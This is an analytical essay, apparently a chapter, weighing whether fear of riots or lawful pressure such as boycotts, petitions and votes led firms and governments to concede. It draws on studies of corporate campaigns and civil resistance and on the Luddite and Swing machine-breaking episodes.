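Governments may also concede and repress at the same time, as the firm does in the 500 million case. Wasow notes that some researchers have linked the riots of the 1960s to higher welfare spending and others to higher police spending. Both findings can be true, since a frightened government can pay for both. So the presence of soldiers at a mill or guards at an office is weak evidence of whether the owner has also given way.

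The Civil Rights Act of 1968, which Congress passed a week after King's death, combined a ban on housing discrimination with an anti-riot measure that conservatives had backed. But the bill was already before Congress when he died, so the April riots cannot be the only reason for either part.

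## The case that lawful, organised pressure does the work

People who credit lawful pressure think many reforms resemble the 1968 ban on housing discrimination: organisers spend years on dull work, a riot breaks out near the end, and the riot gets the credit. They argue that firms and governments give way because they need things that customers, workers, investors or voters can withhold. Voters have used petitions, as supporters of parliamentary reform did in 1831, and referendums, as opponents of nuclear reactors did much later. On this view, disorder adds little to the pressure and may drive away the people whose money and votes it depends on.

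### Bargaining with a firm directly

Campaigners who want to change a firm can lobby for a law or put pressure on the firm directly. The Stanford economist David Baron calls the direct approach private politics. *Going Head to Head* (Baron, 2003) describes it as a contest in which an activist tries to force a company to change its practices without relying on legislation or law enforcement. *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy* (Baron, 2001), which set out his original theory, attributes the activist's power to the chance that the public will support the cause. Baron also distinguishes firms that behave responsibly because it is profitable, because they are generous, or because an activist threatens them. Only the threatened firms are being disciplined, but the three can look the same from outside.

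In 2000, Greenpeace called for a boycott of Coca-Cola, a sponsor of the Sydney Olympics, over the greenhouse gases in its drinks machines. The company promised to stop using them in refrigeration by the 2004 Games.

Baron's main example is Shell's plan to sink the Brent Spar, a disused North Sea oil storage platform, in deep water. In April 1995, 14 Greenpeace activists occupied the platform and brought nine journalists. German drivers began to boycott Shell, and by June sales at its petrol stations there had fallen by 20 to 30 percent. Germany's economics minister said his ministry would join the boycott. Shell gave up the plan that month, although its executives still thought that sinking the platform was best for the environment. The pressure was not purely lawful, since it included the occupation. But in Baron's account, the occupation mainly served to get the dispute on television, and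 much of the harm to Shell came from lost sales.

A petrol company is an easy target for a boycott because drivers can fill up elsewhere at about the same price, while a company that sells machine tools to other manufacturers is harder to hurt. But even a company whose customers can easily switch brands can withstand a boycott threat. In 1982 the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson threatened the brewer Anheuser-Busch with a national boycott unless it gave black-owned businesses more of its trade. The company had a good record of employing minorities, and it sent a black board member to publicise that record in the cities where Jackson was speaking. A year later, Jackson attributed his earlier criticism to "a failure of communication".

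Baron doesn't dismiss boycotts, though he thinks most of them probably fail. The number of vetoes understates a president's influence because Congress writes bills with the veto in mind, and many firms similarly change their policies early to avoid becoming a target. In the late 1990s, for example, BP promised to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 10 percent, and an assistant to its chief executive said that the company might lose customers if it had a poor reputation. Campaigners who launched a boycott of Exxon Mobil in 2001 contrasted the company with others like BP.

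People make the same argument about latent threats of unrest, and it has the same weakness here, since a quiet firm may never have felt threatened. The argument is easier to check when the threat is a boycott, because a firm can talk openly about its reputation with customers and has less reason to hide its concern.

### What protests do to share prices

Share prices give a rough measure of how much harm investors expect from a protest. The sociologists Brayden King and Sarah Soule used them in a 2007 study of 342 protests against American companies between 1962 and 1990, all reported in the *New York Times*.

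A company's shares may fall during a protest simply because the whole market is falling. King and Soule therefore used 239 days of earlier trading to estimate how each company's shares normally moved with the market. They then worked out an "abnormal return" for each day around the protest:

abnormal return = R − (a + bM)

where R is the actual return on the shares that day, M is the return on the market, and a and b come from the earlier trading. For example, if a is 0 and b is 1.2, the shares should rise 1.2 percent when the market rises 1 percent. If they rise only 0.5 percent, the abnormal return is −0.7 percent. King and Soule added up these figures from 20 days before each protest to five days after it, because news of a protest often gets out early.

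On average, the shares did about 1 percent worse than expected. King and Soule put this at about 70 percent of the effect of a corporate acquisition, which is large for protests that typically involved few people. However, some protests coincided with other company news, such as layoffs or a lawsuit. Excluding those cases left 274 protests and an average fall of 0.4 percent, which was on the edge of statistical significance.

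Returns were about 4 percentage points lower when protesters raised labour issues than when they did not, and 5.6 points lower when they raised consumer issues. Each extra paragraph of coverage in the *New York Times* was associated with a further drop of about 0.1 points. Companies that the paper had already covered heavily lost less, perhaps because investors already knew more about them. The size of the crowd, the number of organisations involved and the presence of a boycott made no detectable difference.

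These results fit the case for lawful pressure fairly well. Investors seem to have worried about unhappy workers and customers, whereas investors who mainly feared disorder would presumably have worried more about big crowds. But the average protest drew only about 90 people, which means few of the protests can have looked dangerous, and the study did not compare violent protests with peaceful ones. Only 7 percent of the protests came with a boycott, too few to say much about boycotts. The study shows that protest can cost a firm money, but King and Soule did not measure whether the companies changed their conduct.

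It can be hard to tell lawful pressure from fear, even when a protest is peaceful. In 1960, black students in Greensboro, North Carolina, sat down at lunch counters that served only white people. According to Luders, a manager at Woolworth's said the protest had cost his store about $200,000 and halved its profits for the year, and the store eventually agreed to integrate. Regular customers had stayed away because they found the scene uncomfortable or distasteful. Some of them may have expected trouble, even though the students caused none.

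### Campaigns against governments

The most famous figures for peaceful methods come from attempts to topple governments, expel occupiers or break away from a state. In 2008 the political scientists Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth compared 323 such campaigns from 1900 to 2006 in *Why Civil Resistance Works*. They counted 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns as successes, against 26 percent of the violent ones.

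Stephan and Chenoweth give two main reasons. More people are willing to join a campaign that doesn't require them to fight, and a government that attacks unarmed people is more likely to lose support at home and abroad. Soldiers may also refuse to fire on a peaceful crowd. Large-scale defections by security forces occurred in 52 percent of successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 percent of successful violent ones. But when Stephan and Chenoweth tested whether nonviolent methods made defections more likely, they found no significant effect, so the evidence for this part of the explanation is weaker than for the headline figures.

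The results depend heavily on how campaigns are counted. Stephan and Chenoweth counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. They classed campaigns with a significant amount of violence as violent, though they acknowledge that many movements mixed methods. They also acknowledge that governments may have crushed some peaceful campaigns too early for anyone to record them, which would make peaceful methods look more effective than they are.

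If 53 of every 100 recorded peaceful campaigns succeeded, it would take about 104 unrecorded failures for every 100 recorded campaigns to bring the success rate down to 26 percent, the rate for violent campaigns. That is a lot of missing failures, but not impossible. The list of violent campaigns probably leaves out failures too, because much of it comes from a database of wars that requires at least 1,000 battle deaths.

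Later figures also show nonviolent campaigns succeeding more often than violent ones, but both kinds have succeeded less often since 2010. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) extended the record to 2019 and counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its aim within a year of its peak. Of the 565 campaigns that had ended, 51 percent of the nonviolent ones and 26 percent of the violent ones succeeded. For campaigns since 2010, the rates were less than 34 percent and 8 percent. Chenoweth's research group, the Nonviolent Action Lab, estimates that about 90 percent of movements demanding democracy have been defeated since 2010.

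In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) re-examine Chenoweth and Stephan's book on the same subject and report that it misstated some results in ways that favoured civil resistance. They answer the question in their title with "Not Very." If they are right, we should put much less weight on the two-to-one advantage, but this would not show that violence works better.

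Even a perfect count would be little evidence about riots against machines, because Stephan and Chenoweth deliberately left out "random riots", so their violent campaigns are mostly armed rebellions. Their nonviolent campaigns are not necessarily lawful, since a general strike or a banned march can be peaceful and still break the law. In *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails*, Kadivar and Ketchley (2018) studied unarmed violence in 103 non-democratic countries between 1990 and 2004 and found that riots were associated with later political liberalisation. But the riots need not have caused the reforms, since a government that is already losing control may face more riots.

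In a similar dispute over the United States, Benjamin Case argues that riots there have helped social movements and can make participants feel more powerful. Brian Martin replies in *Towards strategic rioting?* that Case compared riots with peaceful demonstrations, which may be too routine in America to count as nonviolent resistance. If they are, the comparison does not show what a strike would have achieved.

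Firms also differ from governments in ways that could make campaigns against them easier or harder to win. These campaigns usually ask a firm to change one practice, which should be easier to achieve than a president's resignation. But a firm can move its business elsewhere, and it can call on a government's police without having to keep them loyal. The data leave out thousands of campaigns over labour rights, corporate accountability and similar causes, which would be better evidence about firms.

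### When a radical wing helps the moderates

Peaceful and violent campaigners often belong to the same movement. About 40 percent of the nonviolent campaigns in Chenoweth's data had a violent fringe. This complicates the case for lawful pressure, because a moderate group's success may be partly due to the extremists beside it. Social scientists call the effect of a movement's extreme wing on its moderate wing, good or bad, the radical flank effect.

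Extreme tactics usually harm the reputation of the people who use them. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) found this in six experiments on protests that people saw as harmful or highly disruptive. In five of the six, the tactics also reduced support for the movement's central cause.

But moderate groups can gain support even when radical ones lose it. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments that tested this with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Each participant first read about an invented activist group. The researchers independently varied whether its goals were moderate or radical and whether it held peaceful events or used tactics such as blocking traffic or damaging property. Everyone in the same experiment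 then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

In the climate experiment, support for the moderate group averaged 73.2 points among people who had read about radical tactics and 69.3 among those who had read about peaceful ones. People also became more willing to act on its behalf. The gain was small in both experiments, at about a seventh of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers varied. In the animal rights experiment, the group that used radical tactics lost about four times as much support as the moderate group gained.

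Radical goals alone had little effect on the moderates. Simpson and colleagues think radical tactics made the moderates look more reasonable by comparison, so people identified more with the moderates. They found no sign that the radicals reduced support for wider policies on animals or the climate, which fits poorly with the results of the six earlier experiments.

The design probably favoured the moderates. Participants read about one group right after the other, which makes a contrast easy to notice, and nobody tried to persuade them that the groups were really the same, whereas opponents of a real movement surely would.

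Newer work suggests that the effect of radicals on support for moderates depends on how both groups behave. Dasch and colleagues also found in 2024 that radicals could raise support for moderates and lower it for themselves, and Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, set out to repeat one of their two studies. *They're going too far*, a preregistered experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, found that moderate climate activists gained support by openly distancing themselves from radicals. In a 2025 review, which the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month* summarises, Chamberlain and Madsen found many positive effects but thought a negative one more likely when the radicals were violent.

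Chenoweth likewise reports that campaigns with some armed violence tend to do worse, because the violence brings more repression on everyone involved. Both this finding and the experimental results could be right, since people may like the moderates better than before and still be too afraid of the police to join them.

### Do moderates need something worse behind them?

A firm might negotiate with moderates because it likes their proposals, or because it fears the people it would otherwise face. *The Industrial Organization of Private Politics* (Baron, 2012) models the second possibility. In the model, one activist threatens firms with a harmful campaign, while another offers expertise or a public endorsement. Firms compete harder to work with the second activist when the first threatens more harm.

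Suppose a deal with a moderate group would cost a firm 4 million and bring it 3 million in goodwill. The firm would refuse. If the deal would also prevent a hostile campaign expected to cost the firm 2 million, it would be worth 5 million, and the firm would sign. The moderates would get the credit for a deal that the firm would have refused without the threat of that campaign.

Moderates may well need a more hostile campaign behind them, but that campaign could be a lawful boycott, and nobody would have to fear a riot. The participants in the experiments were in no danger, so their preference for moderates is evidence of public sympathy and shows very little about how frightened executives would act. To show that fear of unrest helped, we would want private records of a firm turning to moderates because of that fear, and similar firms that faced only lawful critics and made no such deal.

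Baron's moderates would have a reason to contribute to the hostile campaign, since a stronger threat makes firms more eager to work with moderates. The Austrian moderates, however, did better by disowning the radicals. A moderate group might therefore want radicals to frighten the firm while the public believes the group has no connection to them, which seems hard to sustain for long.

### Where the three views part

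The three views disagree on five points that historical cases can help to settle:

- Whether owners change their conduct before an attack. If fear restrains them, some should drop or delay a technology while their own district is still quiet. If they mostly protect themselves, they should hire guards and carry on. If lawful pressure does the work, changes should follow strikes, boycotts or votes, including in places where nobody expects a riot.
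- Whether states concede or repress. Governments often do both, so the useful question is whether they gave ground on the technology itself or only on something cheaper, such as relief for the poor.
- Whether fear or lawful pressure moves decision-makers. This is the hardest to settle, because petitions and riots often come in the same months and from the same towns.
- Whether gains last. A concession made out of fear may disappear with the danger unless it becomes a law or a contract. Supporters of lawful pressure expect more lasting gains, because a union or a campaign group is still there after the crowd has gone home.
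- Whether pressure reaches mobile, software-based firms. A threshing machine stands in one barn, while a software company can serve a town without owning anything there. This should weaken local threats of unrest, but it may weaken lawful pressure too, especially if the company sells mainly to other businesses or its customers have nowhere else to go. Such a company still needs skilled workers, investors and governments that allow it to operate.

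## The Luddites: what employers and the government did

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1817. They were named after Ned Ludd, an apprentice in a popular story who took a hammer to his stocking frame after someone told him to adjust it. Which employers gave way to them depended largely on how easy the machines were to attack. A stocking frame in a village cottage was about as easy to attack as a threshing machine in a barn, while a cloth mill with soldiers inside was much harder.

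### Three trades with different complaints

The attacks began in Nottinghamshire among framework knitters, who made stockings, mostly on rented frames. Merchants called hosiers gave out the work and paid by the piece. The knitters were angry about falling piece rates, untrained workers and "cut-ups", which were cheap stockings cut from flat cloth and sewn up the back. Cut-ups were made on wide frames, but as Randall (2006) points out in *'Engines of Mischief'*, knitters had long used them for other goods without dispute. Griffin also thinks most of the early Midlands attacks targeted employers more than machines.

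On 11 March 1811, after a demonstration in Nottingham, a crowd broke about fifty frames in the village of Arnold. *Rural Luddism and the makeshift economy of the Nottinghamshire Framework Knitters* (Roberts, 2017) counts 151 incidents in the two main waves, from March to April 1811 and from October 1811 to February 1812. *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution* (Horn, 2005) puts the losses at about 1,000 of 25,000 frames.

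Roberts argues that historians have made these attacks sound too gentle. Luddites stabbed a woman in Mansfield who tried to stop them breaking her frames, and left her for dead. They also broke frames to punish fellow knitters who had accepted low rates. One attacker, John Westby, a widower with two young children, died in November 1811 when the defenders of a hosier's house at Bulwell opened fire.

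In Yorkshire, croppers objected to the machine itself. They finished woollen cloth by trimming its surface with hand shears that weighed forty or fifty pounds, and the shearing frame required much less skill to do the same job. From February 1812, croppers smashed these frames in workshops around Huddersfield and Leeds. In Lancashire and Cheshire that spring, crowds attacked mills that used power looms, often during riots over food prices.

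### Who gave way, and for how long

Randall and Roberts record several concessions by employers:

| When | Who | What they conceded | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1811 | Nottingham hosiers | A public meeting recommended the old, higher rates for properly made stockings | Apparently through the summer |
| November 1811 | Some Nottingham hosiers | Better rates, including sixpence more a pair for black silk stockings | Unclear, as many other firms ignored the agreement |
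| December 1811 | Derby hosiers | Quick concessions, about a week after attacks reached Derbyshire | Unclear, but the attacks spread little further into the county |
| By April 1812 | Small Yorkshire cloth dressers | Took down their shearing frames | At least until the attacks on mills had ended |
| April 1812 | Burton and Sons, near Manchester | Announced that they would stop working their power looms | Unclear |

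Binfield (2004), in *Writings of the Luddites*, is gloomier about the knitters' pay, writing that public negotiations in December 1811 failed to return wages, piece rates or frame rents to their earlier levels. This can be reconciled with the table. The March agreement seems to have raised rates for some months, and some firms paid more in November, but the December talks produced no settlement for the whole trade. Horn also lists a halt to cut-ups among the Luddites' "short-lived successes", but this is doubtful, since Randall describes hosiers who persistently refused to give them up.

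Fear of the frame-breakers is the obvious explanation for the pay rise of March 1811. The hosiers met 15 days after the attack on Arnold, and they condemned the frame-breaking at the same meeting where they recommended the old prices. A recovery in trade can't explain the rise, because the market for stockings was shrinking and a hosier with unsold stock would normally want to cut rates. Some hosiers, though, may have been glad of an excuse to stop their rivals from undercutting them.

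Why the agreement collapsed is less clear. Hosiers may have cut rates because trade got worse that autumn and they could no longer afford them, or because a quiet summer had made them less afraid. The season may also have contributed to the quiet. Two London magistrates who went to Nottingham noted that short summer nights gave less opportunity for mischief.

The hosiers also had no way to bind firms that refused to sign. Firms that paid less could undersell a hosier who paid the full rate until someone broke their frames. In November, the knitters published an address that thanked by name the firms paying the better rates. Randall takes this to mean that the Luddites would leave those firms alone.

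Good behaviour did not always protect owners. The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* reproduces a reward poster from January 1812 in which a group of knitters certify that they had never had any reason to complain about their master, whose frames a crowd had just broken, though they may have been saying what he wanted to hear. In Yorkshire, James Brook took his new shearing frame apart because he feared an attack, but the Luddites smashed it anyway, though they spared his hand shears. An owner has much less reason to comply with a threat if he may lose his machine either way.

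The owners of the big Yorkshire mills conceded nothing. William Cartwright built stone defences at the windows of his mill at Rawfolds and kept soldiers there every night. When a large party of Luddites attacked in April 1812, he and the soldiers fired on them, and two of the attackers died of their wounds. A few days later some croppers shot at Cartwright and missed. Later that month they killed William Horsfall, another mill owner, who had protected his mill with cannon, as he rode home from market.

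The croppers gained nothing from his death. The fortified mills kept their frames running, and their lower costs let them keep undercutting the small workshops that had given in.

Defenders of Burton's mill in Lancashire shot and killed five people. The crowd returned the next day and destroyed Burton's house. The firm then gave up its looms, reportedly because insurers would not cover its losses, so the insurers' fear may have mattered as much as Burton's. Another large mill, at Westhoughton, burned down with about 170 steam looms inside. But Randall concludes that the Lancashire rioters won no general concessions on the use of power looms.

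### Soldiers, spies and the gallows

The government conceded even less. A 1788 law already punished frame-breaking with up to 14 years' transportation to a penal colony, but nobody had ever used it successfully. In February 1812, ministers introduced a bill to make frame-breaking a capital crime, and it became law by early March. One supporter, Bathurst, told Parliament that peace would be "cheaply purchased by the forfeiture of a few lives".

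George Coldham, the town clerk of Nottingham, was helping to hunt the Luddites, but he warned that the law would backfire. His informants had told him they would stop helping if someone might be hanged on their evidence. Randall thinks Coldham was right about prosecutions, but also that the threat of hanging, together with extra troops, quietened the Midlands.

Horn puts the army sent against the Luddites at 12,000 men. Randall's figures for the three regional commands total nearly 13,000, and he cites an estimate of 35,000 including local militia. General Maitland, who commanded the troops around Manchester, marched 7,000 men through the town over three days as a show of strength. He wrote to the home secretary that such methods could "terrify them into a sense of their own weakness". Maitland and the local magistrates planted spies in Luddite groups. The magistrates also made mass arrests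 and, in Randall's view, probably tortured some suspects.

By Horn's count, the courts hanged more than thirty Luddites in 1812 and 1813, while the Luddites and the machine-breakers of 1830 together killed two people. Neither figure includes the attackers who died at the mills. But Binfield notes that dozens of accused men won acquittals at Lancaster, and the government pardoned others who swore an oath of loyalty.

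Parliament had a chance to make a concession in April 1812, when the knitters petitioned for a law to prevent fraud in their trade and collected more than 10,000 signatures in days. A parliamentary committee heard their case, but the bill lost most of its content before the House of Lords rejected it. Randall thinks that continuing disorder in the county, including the shooting and wounding of a hosier, helped the hosiers defeat it.

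In June 1812 the government repealed the Orders in Council, wartime trade restrictions that had cost the textile industry much of its American market. Binfield lists the repeal among the reasons Luddism ended, along with repression, cheaper food and some concessions by employers. But merchants and manufacturers had also been petitioning for repeal, and Yorkshire had over a million pounds' worth of unsold cloth. Lawful pressure from people with money explains the repeal at least as well as fear of riots does.

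The repeal also came too late to have stopped the machine-breaking, which had largely ended in all three regions by the end of April. Better trade may help explain why it did not soon return on the same scale.

### Heathcoat's move to Devon

Smaller outbreaks continued in the Midlands for several years. On 28 June 1816, Luddites attacked the factory in Loughborough, Leicestershire, where the inventor John Heathcoat made lace by machine. Navickas says in *Afterword* that Heathcoat's firm had cut wages by a third in the slump after the Napoleonic Wars, and that a rumour of plans to move production to Devon set off the attack.

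James Towle and about sixteen other men broke into John Heathcoat's factory, shot at the guards and destroyed the lace machines. A solicitor wrote to the Home Office the next day that the factory held about 53 machines (letter transcribed in Luddite Bicentenary's *29th June 1816*, 2016). Knitting Together's *John Heathcoat* puts their value at between £8,000 and £10,000. Heathcoat moved the business to an old woollen mill at Tiverton, in Devon.

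Navickas says the attack pushed Heathcoat to go, but the rumour had some truth in it. According to Grace's Guide, an online history of British industry, he had already bought the Tiverton mill and was there overseeing work when the Luddites struck. So the attack cannot be the reason he bought it, though it may have made Tiverton his only factory instead of his second. Five years of frame-breaking around Nottingham may also have persuaded him to look elsewhere, in which case the threat of unrest influenced him before the attack did. But Tiverton also had water power, and he may just have wanted a bigger mill.

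The Victorian Web recounts that he claimed damages from the county, which resisted, and that a court awarded him £10,000. He never received any of it because he refused to spend it in Leicestershire. In effect, he turned down £10,000 worth of free machinery, so he must have thought the danger of returning, or the trouble of running two sites, was very great.

The cost of the move fell on several groups:

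- Heathcoat lost his machines and the compensation, but he recovered well. The Tiverton mill grew to about 300 machines, and he represented the town in Parliament from 1832 to 1859, according to the Science Museum Group's *Sir John N. Heathcoat*.
- Many of his workers followed him on foot, a journey of about 200 miles according to the Rotary Club of Tiverton's *John Heathcoat and his impact on Tiverton*.
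- The knitters who stayed in Loughborough ended up even more desperate than before, Navickas says.
- The courts hanged Towle in November 1816 and six other men in April 1817. The University of Nottingham says they died under the 1812 law on frame-breaking, but Knitting Together says that Towle's charge was the attempted murder of a guard.

Tiverton gained a large employer, and Heathcoat eventually had several times as many lace machines as the Luddites had destroyed. Loughborough no longer had the machines, but the lace trade kept using them.

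### France, where owners could not count on troops

Horn argues that machine-breakers had a much greater effect in France because their main wave of attacks came during a revolution. In 1789, crowds in and around Rouen destroyed more than 700 spinning jennies, machines that spun many threads at once. The flatware workshop that Mokyr mentions belonged to Jacques Sauvade, a mechanic in Saint-Étienne. He promised an angry crowd that he would delay his project and gave the mayor two essential cylinders as proof. A crowd wrecked the workshop the next day anyway, and the troops arrived too late to stop it. Two years later he had received 1,500 livres for an investment of 5,000, and he eventually moved his fork-making to another region.

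Horn's best evidence comes from Troyes, a textile city south-east of Paris. In September 1789, a crowd murdered the mayor, Claude Huez, who had been accused on posters of favouring machines. The next day the city's rulers banned mechanised spinning, even though the ban would put at least 800 people out of work. Several leading firms quietly dropped their plans to buy machines. In 1791, local manufacturers told the National Assembly that they had stopped investing because rioters often attacked machines. The manufacturers turned instead to weaving expensive cloth by hand, and substantial investment in machinery did not resume until about 1800.

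Horn contrasts French owners with the English inventor James Hargreaves. After crowds destroyed his spinning jennies in the 1760s, Hargreaves set up again in Nottinghamshire, a county already known for frame-breaking. Horn thinks English owners could take such risks because the state would protect them. French owners lacked that assurance in the 1790s, and he thinks the resulting delay helped England get about a generation ahead in technology.

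This is persuasive about Troyes, but less so about France as a whole. Horn acknowledges that two earlier historians, Charles Ballot and Frank Manuel, did not think workers' hostility was a serious obstacle to machines in France. He also reports that French workers broke almost no machines between 1791 and 1814. Owners might have been too frightened to install any at first, but that would not explain the later years. Under Napoleon, he says, textile owners believed their workers were under control and tried to mechanise, but failed because of war, poor transport, and shortages of raw materials and skilled labour. Some of the same problems probably held them back in the 1790s too. The manufacturers of Troyes also had a reason to exaggerate their fears, because they were asking the National Assembly for money when they described them.

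Horn also says that English owners faced no genuine threat of revolution, but English ministers thought there might be one. Richard Ryder, the home secretary, told Parliament in 1812 that Luddism was "a system bordering almost on insurrection". So the two countries may have differed less in how frightened their rulers were than in whether those rulers could rely on their troops.

### Applying the four tests

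The timing test supports fear as the reason for the hosiers' pay rise in March 1811, but it is less useful for judging whether fear kept owners from installing machines. Randall writes that Yorkshire owners were slow to install shearing frames, partly because they feared retaliation. If so, the threat of unrest was delaying the use of machines years before the Yorkshire attacks of 1812. But more owners began to install them from 1809, the year Parliament repealed the old laws on cloth finishing, so owners may have been waiting for the law to change.

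Comparing employers by their exposure to attack gives a clearer result. Small workshops and large mills in Yorkshire used the same shearing frames during the same slump. The workshops, which nobody could guard, gave up the frames, while the mills kept them. The comparison is imperfect because the small cloth dressers had bought their frames reluctantly and perhaps needed less persuading to give them up.

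There are few private records from the employers. The hosiers' public resolutions and newspaper notices show that they made concessions but do not prove why. The government's papers are much better evidence. Ministers, generals and magistrates wrote to each other about insurrection, mostly about how to crush it.

If employers made concessions out of fear, we would expect those concessions to lapse once the threat eased. The hosiers' rates did fall back after a quiet summer, though worsening trade could also have caused this. The small dressers had still not put their frames back after the attacks on mills stopped, but raids for weapons and threats continued, so the danger had not really passed.

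Fear of the Luddites changed how some employers acted, mainly those who could not protect their machines, but the pay concessions lasted months at most. Richer owners fortified their mills, and Heathcoat moved away. The government was also frightened, but it had enough troops to suppress the Luddites and conceded nothing on wages or machines.

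## The Swing riots: whether fear kept threshing machines out of use

The farm labourers who broke threshing machines in 1830 appear to have won a longer-lasting concession than the Luddites did. In many English districts, farmers did not widely use the machines again until about 1840, a delay Griffin calls arguably the riots' greatest success. But the same districts had far more labourers than jobs, so farmers may have had little use for the machines whether or not they feared unrest.

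### Winter work

Threshing loosens grain from its husks. Before machines, labourers did it indoors over the winter by beating the crop with a flail. The economists Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, estimate that threshing provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. They cite a Canterbury landowner who said that threshing in his parish, where nobody had a machine, would keep at least fifteen men busy until May. A horse-powered machine let each worker thresh about five times as much, and a water-powered one about ten times as much.

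Few labourers liked threshing with a flail, which Collins, in *The Diffusion of the Threshing Machine in Britain, 1790-1880*, describes as hard, monotonous and dusty work. But they objected to the machine because they lost income unless the farmer spent the savings on other jobs for them, and they preferred slow, badly paid work that lasted.

### The riots and their punishment

The first attack came on 24 August 1830 in the Elham Valley, in Kent. A gang of labourers, craftsmen and small farmers had warned local farmers to stop using their machines. Griffin writes that some farmers stopped and the gang targeted those who did not. Labourers across southern and eastern England followed the example, and many farmers received threatening letters signed "Swing", an invented leader.

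In *Captain Swing*, a look back at Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé's 1969 book of the same name, Randall (2009) reports that local historians have since counted 3,283 incidents. These include 1,292 cases of arson and 539 attacks on threshing machines, 514 of them in the second half of 1830. Rioters also demanded higher wages, better poor relief and lower tithes, the payments farmers owed to the church.

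Burning a hayrick carried the death penalty, while breaking a threshing machine carried at most seven years' transportation. The first Kent machine-breakers got only four days in gaol, and Griffin thinks this leniency encouraged others. Later courts were much harsher, passing 252 death sentences, hanging 19 people and transporting about 500 to Australia. The unrest also killed four men who were fighting a fire at a farm in Whitstable, Kent, in January 1831. Someone had sent the farmer threatening letters about his threshing machine.

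### More machines, more riots

Caprettini and Voth studied whether threshing machines caused the riots. Any such study must also consider the reverse, that fear of riots kept machines away, because frightened farmers would have bought fewer machines where riots were most likely.

Nobody at the time counted threshing machines, so the two economists searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830. They found 549 advertisements, most of them for farms that had a machine or from manufacturers who named their customers, and added the machines mentioned in official farm surveys. Across 9,674 parishes, riots broke out in 26.1 percent of those with a recorded machine and 13.6 percent of those without one. After adjusting for population density, the share of people in farming and several other differences, each extra machine was associated with about 0.35 to 0.39 more riots.

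That figure could mislead if farmers took the danger into account when they bought machines. Caprettini and Voth therefore looked for a factor that affected the number of machines but was unrelated to local anger, and they chose soil type. Farmers tended to sow wheat on lighter land because heavy clay was hard to work, and wheat was the only crop that early machines could thresh at a profit. Parishes on light soil therefore tended to have more machines for reasons unconnected with fear. Before 1830, they had not been noticeably more riotous than parishes on clay.

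After the same adjustments, a parish entirely on heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines than a parish with none, and 0.218 fewer riots. If soil affected riots only through machines, then

extra riots per machine = 0.218 / 0.034 ≈ 6.4

With a further adjustment for region, the answer is about 6.6. Either way, it is more than sixteen times the simple estimate.

### Why the gap does not prove deterrence

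A gap like this would appear if farmers avoided using machines in dangerous parishes. The parishes where people were angriest would have had many riots but few machines, so machines would appear to provoke less rioting than they did. The soil estimate would not have this bias, so it would be higher.

But poor records would also produce a gap. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those parishes had ever appeared in a newspaper advertisement for one. The advertisements therefore omitted about nine in ten of the parishes known to have had machines.

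The larger estimate can't be taken at face value. The economists recorded about 600 machines. At 6.4 riots each, these would account for over 3,800 riots, but the parishes in the study had only about 3,000 riots of any kind. Each recorded machine must therefore represent several that nobody advertised.

If the count included only 36 of every 320 machines everywhere, the true difference between heavy and light soil would be about 0.30 machines instead of 0.034, and the estimate would fall from 6.4 riots per machine to about 0.7. The lower end of the margin of error would be about 0.36, which is in line with the simple estimate. This correction is rough, since the farm surveys may have included some machines that the newspapers missed, and missing machines distort the simple estimate as well. Still, bad records could explain most of the gap between the two estimates, and perhaps all of it,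 even if fear deterred no farmers from using machines.

Caprettini and Voth list deterrence as one of three possible sources of error and say that anecdotes from the period make it a valid concern, but they do not claim to have measured it. Their example is an Oxfordshire farmer who had his land dug with spades instead of ploughed because he "had so many hands thrown upon him". He seems to have been responding more to a surplus of labourers than to fear of a riot.

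A more informative test would check whether farmers in parishes with a history of riots later bought fewer machines than farmers on similar soil elsewhere. The researchers collected reports of 679 earlier cases of arson and machine-breaking, which they used to check that soil was not linked to older unrest. But even the comparison of machine purchases might miss a real effect, because only one machine in ten is on record.

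### Farmers who put their machines away

The direct evidence is better. Collins reports that after the riots many farmers laid their machines aside to placate the labourers or because their landlords told them to. A Marlborough magistrate in Wiltshire wrote to the home secretary that owners had themselves put out most of the machines that crowds destroyed. Hammond and Hammond (1911) quote his letter in *The Last Labourers' Revolt*, along with a man from Market Lavington who thought nearly all the county's farmers were willing to destroy their machines or set them aside.

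A farmer who brought out his threshing machine for the crowd may have been trying to save his barn, but he may also have been glad to be rid of the machine. Griffin points out that expensive machines gave large farmers an advantage over small ones, and that a farmer bribed men to break one during the East Anglian riots of 1822. Some farmers in 1830 also hoped the labourers would help them get their rents and tithes reduced.

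Magistrates and landowners also recommended giving up the machines. On 24 November 1830, the magistrates of North Walsham, in Norfolk, published a notice blaming the disturbances mainly on threshing machines and low wages. They advised farmers to stop using the machines and pay able-bodied men ten shillings a week, and promised to enforce the law against rioters (The Peel Web, *The Swing Riots in Norfolk, 1830*). Two days later, according to The Spectator, the county's high sheriff, Lord Orford, Sir Jacob Astley and almost everyone else at a meeting in Hackford resolved not to use threshing machines on their own land. On the way there, Astley had taken refuge in a brewery because people were throwing stones at him.

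Fear almost certainly influenced that meeting. The resolution also counts as discipline, since the landowners gave up the machine itself. But it did not bring general peace. The next day, a crowd of several hundred wrecked the machinery at a Norfolk paper mill.

Some people made concessions before any trouble reached them. Lord Ebrington raised wages in parts of Devon that were still quiet, and later apologised for it. Griffin also cites research suggesting that early increases in wages and poor relief helped to limit protest in north-west Wiltshire. These are among the closest examples in the history of Swing to a latent threat having an effect. But they concerned pay rather than machines, and sympathy may have partly motivated them, since Ebrington had been struck by how little the labourers earned.

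### Lord Melbourne's rebuke

At Hungerford, in Berkshire, a young carpenter called William Oakley told a group of magistrates, "You gentlemen would not speak to us now, only you are afraid". The magistrates agreed to the wages his crowd demanded and handed over five pounds as well.

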